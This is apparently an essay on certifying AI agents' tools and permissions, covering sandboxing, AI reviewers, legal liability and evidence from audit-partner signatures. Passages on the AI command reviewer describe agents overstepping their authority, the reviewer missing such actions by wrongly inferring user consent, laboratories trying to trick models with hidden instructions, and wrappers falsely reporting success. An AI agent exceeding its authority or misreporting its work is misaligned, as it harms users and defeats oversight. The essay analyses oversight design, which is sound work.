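Enforced limits reduce how many decisions people have to make. A sandbox restricts what an agent can reach, so the software can let the agent act freely inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The sandbox provides this protection only if someone has configured it correctly.

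The same idea would reduce the certifier's work. If three-quarters of the company's policy changes stay within limits the certifier has already approved, and confirming this takes ten minutes, the average review takes 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 90 = 30 minutes. The certifier can then handle 30 changes a week instead of ten. Romanchuk and Bondar would reply that this only raises the threshold, but the higher threshold is enough for a company with 25 changes a week.

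Someone still has to choose the limits and notice which ones are missing. Software can't determine whether 220 kPa is safe for the gas utility's old pipes in summer unless an engineer has asked the question and run the simulation. A short list gives the certifier time to ask about each limit, but it also makes each mistake more serious, because nobody will review the thousands of calls that each limit allows.

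### AI reviewers and outside laboratories

In Anthropic's experiment, an AI model that checked each command blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, or 89%. The model stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that the model had allowed. Given these figures, relying on a tired person instead of the AI check would be hard to justify.

It did less well on real mistakes. According to Anthropic's earlier post, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without mentioning that this could mean overwriting the project's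 history.

A certifier could help with this weakness by stating in advance what counts as consent for each dangerous action. The certifier would also have to decide which systems the AI reviewer should trust, what miss rate is tolerable and when the decision must go to a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that extra automatic checks make ritual review worse. As reviewers see more green ticks, they spend less of their limited time on the code and gradually lose the habit of reading it. This is plausible, but it concerns who understands the decision, whereas Anthropic's figures measure how many dangerous commands get through. An AI reviewer could make the gas network safer while the certifier understands less of what they sign. The certifier could limit that loss of understanding by reviewing a sample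 of changes before seeing the AI's opinion.

Outside laboratories could do the testing that every user of a common wrapper would otherwise repeat. If 200 companies use the same email wrapper, one laboratory can spend two weeks attacking it, which is more time than any single certifier could spend. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did similar work with Anthropic. Apollo first shared some successful attacks so that Anthropic could improve its AI reviewer, then, as a precaution, tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

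A laboratory's result applies only to what it tested. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to trick three Claude models with hidden instructions while the AI reviewer was on, and none succeeded. It also tested a rival product from OpenAI, but by the time Anthropic published the results, OpenAI had released a new version that could have performed differently. The certifier would therefore have to check that the company uses the tested version and settings, and that the laboratory's conditions resemble the company's. A laboratory also could not check the controllers at the gas utility's own stations.

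### Freedom to refuse

Romanchuk and Bondar define authority as a formal right, so an employee who would be fired for refusing to sign would still have it, despite having very little authority in practice. Their model does include organisational pressure for speed as one of its conditions, and the certifier would feel that pressure most when a refusal would delay a launch.

The consequences of a mistake also push reviewers towards approval. Baumer and colleagues observe that if a reviewer wrongly removes an access right, people notice quickly and the reviewer alone is responsible. The mistake stays hidden when a reviewer wrongly keeps one, and everyone who approved it before shares the responsibility. A certifier who wrongly blocks the set-point tool will hear from the control room that night, but a bad rule may cause no trouble for years. Independence would not remove this bias completely,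 since the students in Baumer's experiment had no manager to please and still kept more access rights than they should have.

A company can make refusal easier. The certifier should report to someone who is not responsible for the launch date, and dismissing the certifier should require approval from the board or a safety committee. The company should keep every refusal on file with its reasons, and show it to any other certifier asked to sign the same policy. Otherwise a manager could keep asking until someone agreed. The certifier also needs the right to say that there is no time for a proper review this week, which is probably harder than saying that the policy is unsafe.

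An outside certifier doesn't report to anyone at the company, but the company can hire someone more agreeable next year. Longer contracts would help, as would paying by the hour instead of by the signature. An outsider also knows less about the network and might never hear, for example, that a crew had replaced a controller. For the gas utility, a protected employee is probably the better choice for routine changes, with an outsider checking the work once or twice a year.

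That outsider could test the certifier the way Anthropic tested its paid testers, by slipping a few faulty policies in among the real ones and making sure none could take effect. If the certifier catches nine out of ten in a quiet month and four out of ten in a busy one, the company has a rough measure of its own τ, and the certifier has evidence for demanding fewer changes or more help.

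## What personal liability adds to the firm's liability

If a certified tool at the gas utility causes an explosion, the injured households will sue the utility or one of its suppliers, because an individual engineer can rarely pay the damages. Making the certifier liable as well therefore does little for the victims. It is worth doing only if it makes certifiers more careful and the benefit of that care outweighs the side effects.

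### Who pays when nobody has signed

Suppose the wrapper, which nobody has certified, sends 205 to the station that works in pounds per square inch, the relief valve sticks, and a main bursts under a street.

In the United States and England, an employer is liable for harm that its staff negligently cause in the course of their work. If the utility's own programmer carelessly left out the unit conversion, the households can claim from the utility without showing that any manager was at fault. The utility may also have been negligent itself, for example by never testing that station. The programmer is liable too, but claimants rarely sue someone who can't pay.

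Employers rarely recover damages from their employees either. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held that an employer could recover from a lorry driver the damages it owed for his careless driving. The employer's insurers had brought the claim in its name. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims against employees unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

In California, a company can't avoid these claims by arguing that its AI agent caused the harm autonomously. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars that defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It was mostly a precaution, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had won with this argument. Air Canada tried a similar argument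 in British Columbia after its chatbot promised a passenger a discount that did not exist. The airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity, but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

Claimants in California still have to prove their case, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. An outside certifier could therefore leave victims worse off, because each defendant pays only its own share of damages for things like pain and suffering. If a jury awarded $10 million for these and put 30% of the fault on a certifier who had only $1 million to pay, the victims could lose $2 million that they might have collected from the utility. An employee's signature would not reduce what the victims could collect, because the utility is liable for its employees' negligence.

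The company that supplied the wrapper may be liable even if nobody was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. If the gas utility were in the EU and wrote its own wrapper, it would be the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use.

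The households would have to prove a defect, their damage, and a causal link between the two, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as a wrapper does when it turns 205 kPa into 205 psi. If the claim is too technical for the claimant to prove fully, showing that a defect is likely can be enough. The defendant can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

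A supplier can't use a contract to limit this liability towards an injured person. Terms of service that make the user responsible for checking an agent's work may determine which company ultimately pays, but they don't affect the household's claim. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such a tool into its own product is also liable for the tool's defects.

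The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A shop in the same street could not use it to claim for stock. The bank customers who missed their rent after an agent froze their accounts could not use it either, because they lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with a warning from JPMorgan Chase on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

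A directive binds private companies only through national law, and several countries are late. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025, updated August 2026), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, listed Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws. Germany's parliament passed its bill in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not even sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. The national laws also differ. Germany and eight other countries chose to let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's draft does not. A supplier might well try this defence if an agent was tricked in a newly discovered way.

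The EU has had no separate proposal on liability for AI since 2025, when the European Commission withdrew the one it had made three years earlier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded a new law in October 2026, and that a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough.

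The product liability directive makes manufacturers, importers and distributors liable, among others, but not a person who only certifies a wrapper. The certificate would still matter in court, because a household with a plausible claim could demand to see it. The gas utility's draft includes an entry admitting that the agent can mistake a broken main for high demand, which would help show that the utility knew of the danger. The utility's lawyers might therefore press the certifier to write less down. A regulator that wants honest certificates should make the list of known limits compulsory.

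### Strict liability, negligence and malpractice

If the law made certifiers liable, it would have to define what they did wrong. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) compares three standards that courts could apply to people who build AI. Each would treat a certifier differently.

| Standard | What the court decides | Certifier who missed the unit conversion | Certifier who missed a new way of tricking the agent |
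|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whether the activity or product caused the harm | Liable | Liable |
| Ordinary negligence | Whether a reasonable person with the same skills would have taken more care | Almost certainly liable | Depends on what the jury thinks was reasonable |
| Professional malpractice | Whether the person departed from what the profession customarily does | Liable if certifiers normally test units | Not liable if the review followed accepted practice |

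Choi explains that malpractice differs from ordinary negligence in who sets the standard, though many people assume it is just a stricter form of negligence. The jury in an ordinary negligence case can decide that everyone in a trade has been careless, but in a malpractice case it can only ask whether the defendant followed the customs of the profession. Those customs usually have to be established by expert witnesses, and can include the methods of a respectable minority. Many states also require a member of the profession to sign a certificate of merit before a malpractice claim can proceed, which discourages weak claims.

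Choi would reserve this treatment for work that depends on judgement because the science is uncertain, that sometimes ends badly even when people do it well, and that society needs anyway. Medicine is the standard example, since juries would too easily blame a surgeon for every death. A licence or a code of ethics is neither necessary nor sufficient to qualify.

He thinks conventional software development passes these tests, but he is less sure about training AI models. In 2024 he judged that society did not yet depend on AI, so those who build it should face strict liability for now. He compares this with early aviation, when US law made operators pay for crashes regardless of fault because flying was dangerous and few people needed it. He expects courts to change the standard as AI becomes essential, moving to ordinary negligence where experts agree on the right methods and to malpractice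 where they don't. The aviation comparison gets weaker as more businesses rely on agents.

Strict liability seems right for the utility and its suppliers, and wrong for the certifier. A company that pays for every accident can decide whether the agent is worth running, and can spread the cost over thousands of customers. The certifier can do neither, and would owe the same amount after a careful review as after a careless one.

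Choi's later division works well for the certifier. Engineers already agree that somebody should test units and refused calls, so a certifier who skips those tests should be liable for ordinary negligence. Searching for dangerous combinations of tools depends more on judgement, so the malpractice standard would protect a certifier who did a competent review but was unlucky.

Judging certifiers by the customs of their profession would protect them too well if those customs were bad. If most certifiers only checked whether the automatic tests had passed, a certifier who did the same would have followed accepted practice. Under ordinary negligence law, courts can find even a common practice negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a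 sensible precaution. Courts should probably keep that power until certifiers have customs worth deferring to.

Tobey (2018) reports in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* that a US federal appeals court accepted a malpractice claim against a software developer in 1989, but that courts since then have almost always rejected such claims. Most pointed out that the industry lacked uniform training, its own standards and state licences. A licensing scheme for certifiers would supply all three, which would make certifiers much easier to sue for malpractice.

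### What a certifier stands to lose

Liability can only threaten people with the loss of what they have. If a failure causes harm L, the certifier's assets are W, and the chance that anyone makes the certifier pay is q, then the certifier's expected loss after an accident is

S = q × min(L, W)

where min means the smaller of the two. Take invented figures of $50 million for the harm, $1 million for the assets and 10% for the chance of a sanction. The certifier has $100,000 at stake, which is 0.2% of the harm. For the expected penalty to equal the harm, a court would have to demand $500 million from the one certifier in ten it caught, and no certifier could pay that.

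The certifier has even less at stake when deciding whether to spend another day on a review. If the extra day would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, it is worth $500,000 to the people who would bear the harm and $1,000 to the certifier.

Employers and insurers further reduce what an individual would pay personally. Many companies promise to indemnify their staff, which means covering claims and legal costs that arise from their work, and California requires employers to cover an employee's losses from doing the job. An outside certifier would normally buy professional insurance.

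| Arrangement | Most the certifier can lose | At a 10% chance of sanction |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity or insurance | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Employer pays 90% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Insurance with a $50,000 excess | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Employer pays everything | $0 | $0 |
| Loss of a licence that adds $50,000 a year to earnings for 15 years | $750,000 | $75,000 |

An insurer might replace some of the income a person loses when their licence is suspended, but it cannot let them go on certifying. Suspension is therefore a more dependable threat than damages once employers start paying the damages for their staff. A regulator can also forbid firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees, as the FCA does.

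Banning insurance against claims by victims would be a mistake. A policy that pays up to $5 million can give victims five times what the certifier owns. The insurer also has a reason to check the certifier's work, and it can ask for test records, charge more after a bad year and refuse cover to someone who signs forty wrappers in an afternoon. The certifier still has some reason to be careful, because they have to pay the excess and could lose their licence.

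### Public penalties and discipline by the firm

Economists have a good argument for leaving the certifier's punishment to the employer. If the utility has to pay for all the harm its agent causes, it will want careful certifiers and can choose the cheapest way to get them. It knows far more than a court about who had enough time, who ignored a warning and who was covering for a colleague. It can dock a bonus for a small lapse, years before any accident. Courts also make mistakes, so a public penalty frightens even careful certifiers, and the utility will have to pay them more to accept that risk.

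This argument fails if the utility does not expect to pay for all the harm. A start-up with $2 million in the bank has little reason to fear a $50 million claim, since it would go bankrupt before paying most of it. A larger company may think nobody will trace the damage to its agent, or may treat a fine as an ordinary cost. A company like that might reward the certifier for signing quickly, and it will not discipline them for it afterwards.

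Even a company with the right motives is limited in how severely it can punish its employees. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in a 1993 article on penalties for employees that dismissal is usually the worst a firm can do, so public fines or imprisonment can sometimes add useful deterrence. A firm also can't dismiss someone who has already left. A certifier may sign in December and have a better job by the time the main bursts, but a licensing board's penalty would still apply to them there.

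The penalty can be far smaller than the $50 million and still work, because it only has to outweigh what the certifier gains by being careless, which might be a free afternoon or a manager's goodwill. Reinier Kraakman made a similar point in his 1986 article on gatekeepers, people such as auditors and lawyers who can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate. They usually share little of the profit from the misconduct, so a moderate penalty can be enough. The $1,000 in the example would probably persuade a certifier to spend an extra day on review, but it would not make them give up a $20,000 launch bonus. A company that pays certifiers for meeting launch dates can therefore cancel the effect of the liability without breaking any rule.

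Personal penalties add most where the firm is poor, short-sighted or likely to escape detection, and least at a well-insured utility that expects to pay for any harm it causes. Lawmakers would have trouble telling such firms apart in advance, which is one reason to impose personal duties for dangerous tools at every firm, not only at those that look unreliable.

### Executives who certify accounts

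Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after large frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls. A separate section makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it does not meet the law's requirements, with up to 20 years in prison in the worst cases.

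The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce section 302 without proving that an executive lied. The rule covers negligent as well as intentional conduct, as the law professor Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle*. But the SEC has hardly used this power. From 2020 to 2024 it brought fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs for false certification, compared with 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 financial year alone.

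The SEC has never brought a case solely for negligent certification, and it has apparently brought only one solely for knowing misconduct in certifying. It normally adds the certification charge to a fraud case. Executives have settled claims based on negligence, but the Steinbergs found that the SEC adds a fraud claim if the matter goes to court. Most of the people the SEC pursued ran small companies.

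The Steinbergs want more enforcement and call the SEC's restraint a deliberate policy choice. We can't tell from their count how many certificates were false, so we don't know what share of careless executives went unpunished. Having to sign may have made some executives more careful, which would leave fewer violations to find. The SEC can also often get similar penalties by proving fraud.

Even so, an executive who signs without reading but does not lie has had very little to fear from this rule. In the earlier formula, q is close to zero for negligence. If q were 0.1% for a certifier with $1 million, the stake after an accident would be $1,000, and the extra day of review would be worth $10. A rule on agents' tools that copied the wording of section 302 would probably apply to certifiers who faked their tests but not to those who never ran them.

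Frequent small penalties would deter careless certifiers better than rare large ones. A licensing board could inspect a random sample of certificates each year and reprimand anyone whose evidence did not support the signature. It would not have to wait for an explosion or prove what the certifier was thinking. With a 20% chance of inspection and a $5,000 fine, a certifier who skipped the tests would expect to lose $1,000 a year.

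### Refusals, fees and who takes the job

Personal liability can also make certifiers too cautious. Suppose the set-point tool saves the utility $200,000 a year and its expected harm is $10,000, so the utility should use it. The certifier gets none of the savings. If the yearly accident risk is 0.5%, the chance of sanction after an accident is 10%, and the certifier has $1 million of assets at stake, signing carries an expected loss of $500 a year. Refusing carries no such loss if the law protects refusals. Doctors face a similar choice when they order tests mainly to avoid being sued.

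Personal liability would not always lead to a safer tool. If the certifier refuses the agent, the duty engineer goes back to setting pressures by hand, perhaps with more mistakes. A second opinion could correct some of these refusals if the second certifier sees the reasons for the first.

Certifiers will want payment for the risk. Someone who signs 40 certificates like this one faces an expected loss of about $20,000 a year, and will probably want more than that to accept a small chance of losing everything. A rival with only $50,000 in assets faces an expected loss of $1,000 for the same work. The rival can charge much less, so companies that hire on price will end up with the certifiers who have the least to lose. Compulsory insurance would largely solve this problem, because a careless certifier with no money would then have to pay a high premium.

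Some qualified people will avoid the job whatever it pays. The best evidence is from finance and is fairly thin. Blackett-Ord's *Held to account* (2018) reports a survey of senior managers and compliance officers in the UK, the United States, Singapore and Hong Kong. Half thought that regulators scrutinised managers about the right amount, one in ten thought too little, and just over a quarter thought too much. Blackett-Ord also saw emerging evidence that fear of lasting punishment could put people off senior roles. His firm advised companies on regulation, and the survey asked for opinions instead of counting resignations. The results suggest that most managers can accept personal accountability when the role comes with authority and a large salary, but a certifier two or three levels down may have neither.

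### Blame without control

People in that position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls moral crumple zones. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral one protects the technology and the company behind it, because the blame falls on a person who had little control over what happened.

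One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made the accident worse by acting on what they saw, and much of the early blame fell on them. Agents' tools can mislead people in the same way. Owotogbe and colleagues found wrappers that reported success after the underlying operation had failed, and a duty engineer who trusted such a report could easily take the blame for the tool's fault.

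The person who takes most of the blame for a system's failure may also have done something wrong, which makes the unfairness harder to see. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers had contributed to the crash. A prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

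A certifier could be in a better position than the operators or the driver, because the certifier acts in advance and can refuse to approve a tool. But naming a certifier who lacks the capacity to review the tools would only decide beforehand who takes the blame.

Chief information security officers are responsible for defending systems that other departments build and pay for. Many of them already fear personal liability because of two recent cases, though the details of those cases are less alarming than the headlines.

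Joe Sullivan was Uber's security chief in 2016, when hackers copied data on about 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach, and Sullivan had recently testified to it. He arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Prosecutors charged him over this cover-up, not over his failure to keep the hackers out, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

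Tim Brown's case at SolarWinds is closer to a certifier's. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, which reached thousands of customers. In October 2023 the SEC sued both SolarWinds and Brown, who ran its security, alleging that they had misled investors about its defences. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but let the SEC continue with fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website. The SEC said SolarWinds did not follow the password rules and access controls described in that statement. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and can't bring those claims again.

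The statement on the website resembles a certificate, because it told outsiders how well the company controlled access to its systems. A certifier who writes that the agent "has only the access it needs" without checking could face a similar claim. One who lists what they did and did not test has much less to fear. But Brown spent two years defending a case that ended without any finding against him, and a certifier would have to consider that burden too. An indemnity for legal fees, repayable if a court finds dishonesty, would remove most of the burden, while carelessness would still have consequences.

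### A signature as grounds to refuse

Personal liability can also strengthen an employee's position against a manager, as Sharma argues for AI engineers. When a manager presses for a signature, the certifier can answer that signing would put their own licence at risk.

Even if the signature has legal effect and the certifier is safe from dismissal, the certifier's personal stake has to be larger than what the manager can offer or threaten. A stake of $1,000 is too small. Losing a licence worth $750,000 is probably enough, provided the board actually suspends people for careless signatures.

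A written certificate can also protect the certifier after an accident. If the certifier recorded that the agent wrongly raised the pressure in six of 300 simulated main breaks, and the managers accepted that risk, the managers are responsible if the agent makes the same mistake in a real break. The law could make this explicit by holding certifiers liable only for the items they signed and judging them on what they could have found out at the time. It could also cap damages at, say, a year's pay, except in cases of dishonesty, and leave serious negligence to the licensing board.

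None of this protection should extend to the company. By contrast, under SB 813, a California bill pending in June 2025, certification by a private body would have created a presumption against liability for harm from an AI model or application, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. Victims would have had to rebut that presumption. If the gas utility could use such a certificate, it would benefit from choosing the least demanding certifier. The households would have a harder claim against the utility, and even if their claim against the engineer were easy, the engineer would have only $1 million to pay them.

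## Whether sign-off improves outcomes

A certifier's signature is worth requiring only if it prevents harm. The closest test comes from auditing, where several countries have made the partner in charge of an audit sign the report, or have published the partner's name. Companies needed audits both before and after these changes, so researchers could isolate the effect of adding the name. They found clear gains in Britain, no substantial change in the Netherlands and very little in the United States. Results are also mixed in fields that count deaths and injuries, and seem to depend on what people check before they sign.

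### Signatures and names in auditing

In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, suggested that audit partners sign reports in their own names as well as their firm's. Cunningham, Li and colleagues recount the debate in *What's in a Name?* (2019). The PCAOB expected partners to feel more accountable, and pointed to the psychological effect of "the act of signing itself". The large accounting firms replied that partners already had to protect their reputations and satisfy inspectors. They also warned that partners who feared lawsuits would do unnecessary work and charge for it.

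Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of trouble in the accounts.

| Measure | What it captures | Sign of a better audit |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | The part of the gap between profit and cash that a statistical model can't explain | A smaller unexplained part |
| Narrowly met targets | How often a company just reaches a profit target or analysts' forecast | Less often |
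| Qualified reports | How often the auditor states a reservation about the accounts | More often |
| Opinions on internal controls | Whether the auditor's opinion matches what a model predicts for that company | Fewer mismatches |
| Timely losses | How much faster bad news reaches reported profit than good news does | A bigger difference |

Accruals are amounts that count towards profit before any cash changes hands, such as unpaid invoices. Managers can raise profit by assuming that more customers will pay, and a strict auditor would object. But an honest company can also have an unusual year, so none of these measures is a count of bad audits.

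Britain required audit partners to sign audit reports for financial years ending in or after April 2009. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year under the rule with the year before. Abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies just met an earnings threshold, auditors qualified more reports, and reported profits became more informative. Audit fees also rose.

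The rule arrived during a financial crisis that could have changed companies' accounts anyway, so Carcello and Li also compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. Economists call this design difference-in-differences:

Effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A is the group under the new rule, B is the comparison group, and the small numbers 0 and 1 mean before and after the rule. If abnormal accruals fell by 5 points in Britain and by 2 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the rule would be a fall of 3 points. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, and nobody can check that once the rule has started. With these comparisons, Carcello and Li's results still generally supported an improvement.

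Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information*, also found that after the British rule took effect, more analysts followed British companies, and their forecasts became more accurate and closer to one another. The comparison companies were in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had already been signing for at least two years. This comparison helps rule out a general European recovery as the cause, but not another change that happened only in Britain.

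By contrast, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) detected no substantial change on several measures after the Netherlands introduced its rule. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* compared Dutch audits before and after the change, using Britain, which had not yet adopted such a rule, as the comparison. Because a small study can miss a real effect, they also tested whether theirs could have detected one, and the results suggested that any effect was too small to matter economically.

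The United States chose a weaker rule. Since 31 January 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner on a form on the PCAOB's website within 35 days after the audit report first appears in a company's filing. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name. A simple before-and-after comparison by Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the rule had some effect. Abnormal accruals and the predicted risk of misstatement fell, though mismatched opinions on internal controls became more common and fees rose.

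Most of this disappeared once the analysis included comparison groups. One group was large companies that had already named their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and published the recording or transcript. Another was companies whose auditors had reported in the seven months before the rule began. On eight of nine quality measures, companies under the new rule did not change significantly more than the comparison companies. Fees rose about 4% more than at the companies that had already named their partners, but not more than in the other group or in a third group of British companies.

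The exception was timely recognition of losses, which improved relative to the first two groups. With nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 37% (1 − 0.95⁹), so one positive result out of nine is weak evidence. Accountants also dispute whether this measure works. Cunningham and colleagues found lower abnormal accruals at some riskier companies, such as those with weak internal controls, but the pattern was not consistent across measures.

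A rule may have had an effect even if the result isn't statistically significant, so the range of plausible effects is more useful. For abnormal accruals in the American data, measured against the companies that had already named their partners, that range was from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Carcello and Li's estimate for Britain was a fall of 0.041, more than twice the largest plausible fall in the American data. Chan Li co-wrote both studies, so a difference in researchers' attitudes is unlikely to explain the gap.

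Dao, Xu and Liu (2019), in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, were more positive about the American rule, which they associated with lower abnormal accruals and a better chance of detecting weak internal controls. The lower accruals resemble the fall that Cunningham and colleagues saw before they added comparison groups. Dao and colleagues also cite research by Cianci and others, who found that partners made more aggressive judgements about write-downs after such rules, the opposite of what regulators want.

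### Why the audit results differ

A British partner signs the report that investors read, whereas an American partner's name appears later in a database. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, had warned that the database would create less accountability. The difference between signing and being listed is consistent with the weaker American result but doesn't explain the Dutch one, because Dutch partners also had to sign.

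American partners also had more to fear before the rule, because PCAOB inspectors reviewed their work, regulators could punish them personally, and investors could sue. British shareholders can't bring American-style class actions, so a personal signature may have added more there. But Blay and colleagues chose Britain as a comparison because its legal and accounting environment resembled the Dutch one. Similar rules had different results in these two similar countries, which suggests that chance or the timing of the British rule may have contributed to the difference.

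The psychological argument has also lost some support. A 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest on forms when they signed at the top instead of the bottom. The original team and others repeated the test with a larger sample in 2020 and found no effect. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 after other researchers showed that data in one of the paper's experiments were fabricated. This research was mainly about where people sign, so it is weak evidence on whether signing is better than not signing.

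The American study probably understates how much naming a certifier would help with agents' tools. It measured the effect of adding a name in a profession that was already inspected and heavily sued, while a certifier in 2026 would start with much less supervision. It also covered only the first year. Accounting errors took more than two years on average to be discovered, so Cunningham and colleagues had to use predicted misstatements instead of counting actual ones. A faulty permission policy could go unnoticed for just as long. Still, a company that only added a certifier's name to its list of agents would be copying the rule with the weakest results.

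### Certified accounts after Enron

Mastrolia (2010), in *Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts*, found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required executives to certify their companies' accounts, companies became less likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts in the second, third and fourth quarters. This is a good sign because companies sometimes adjust their accounts to reach a forecast.

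Any improvement in financial reporting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may not be due to executives certifying the reports. The same law created the PCAOB and tightened the rules on internal controls, and the collapse of Enron and WorldCom had already made investors suspicious. Since all US public companies had to certify their reports, there was no obvious group of similar American companies to compare them with.

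After the law, quarterly reporting improved at companies that had managed their profits aggressively, but got worse at those that had not. Part of this would have happened without the law, because companies with extreme figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. A regulator who required certificates only for agents with a recent incident could see the same improvement and wrongly credit the certifier.

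### What bankers say about accountability

Studies of senior managers' accountability mostly ask the managers whether it works. Their answers are very positive.

Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime, introduced in 2018, required banks to assign specific responsibilities to named directors and executives. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews in 15 organisations. They concluded that the regime made executives feel more accountable, which led to more diligent risk management. They explained this using laboratory research in which people who expect to justify a decision search for more information and think more slowly.

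Some details are useful for certifying tools. *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) reports that problems got resolved because someone knew they had to resolve them, that senior managers consulted risk and compliance staff more, and that committees were less prone to groupthink. The most common complaint was the paperwork needed to document reasonable steps. The interviews gave little evidence of excessive fear or of trouble recruiting executives. Sheedy also reported early findings that people who felt more accountable did not have excessive work stress.

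Only 18 of the 41 interviewees were accountable executives or directors themselves, according to Sheedy's slides on the study, which makes the result a little stronger than if bosses had praised their own diligence. But the regime also deferred executives' variable pay and allowed banks to reduce it after poor results, so money may have changed their behaviour more than a list of responsibilities did. Several banking scandals happened at the same time. Canestrari-Soh acknowledges that the effect might fade as people forget the scandals, and that the regulator had brought no cases under the regime by early 2021.

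British surveys show similar results. UK Finance's *SMCR evolution and reform* (2019) drew on the views of almost 60 senior managers and staff from more than 25 institutions. The banking trade body reported a "meaningful and tangible change" in culture and attitudes to risk (quoted in Mondaq), but less evidence of a similar change among staff below senior management. That is discouraging for permission policies, because the person who writes or reviews them probably works at that lower level. The report also describes criticism that the regime had encouraged people to record decisions instead of looking at culture as a whole.

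The bank regulator's own evaluation, the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), used a larger sample. In it, 94% of participating senior managers and around 95% of firms said that the regime had brought positive changes in behaviour. However, they were giving a regulator their opinion of its own rules. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than a tenth of the relevant financial institutions.

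The evaluation's result on firms' behaviour was less clear. Firms were cutting executives' pay after bad events, but the PRA couldn't tell whether the accountability regime had made the cuts larger or more frequent. According to McKee, Whittaker and Ogston (2019), the FCA interviewed 45 people for an earlier review and found that firms often couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. It is hard to know whether breaches have become rarer if firms can't recognise them.

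In April 2026, the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) said that the regime was "widely regarded" as having improved the safety and soundness of firms. That describes opinion accurately, but none of these surveys shows how many failures the regime prevented, because they had no similar banks outside the regime for comparison.

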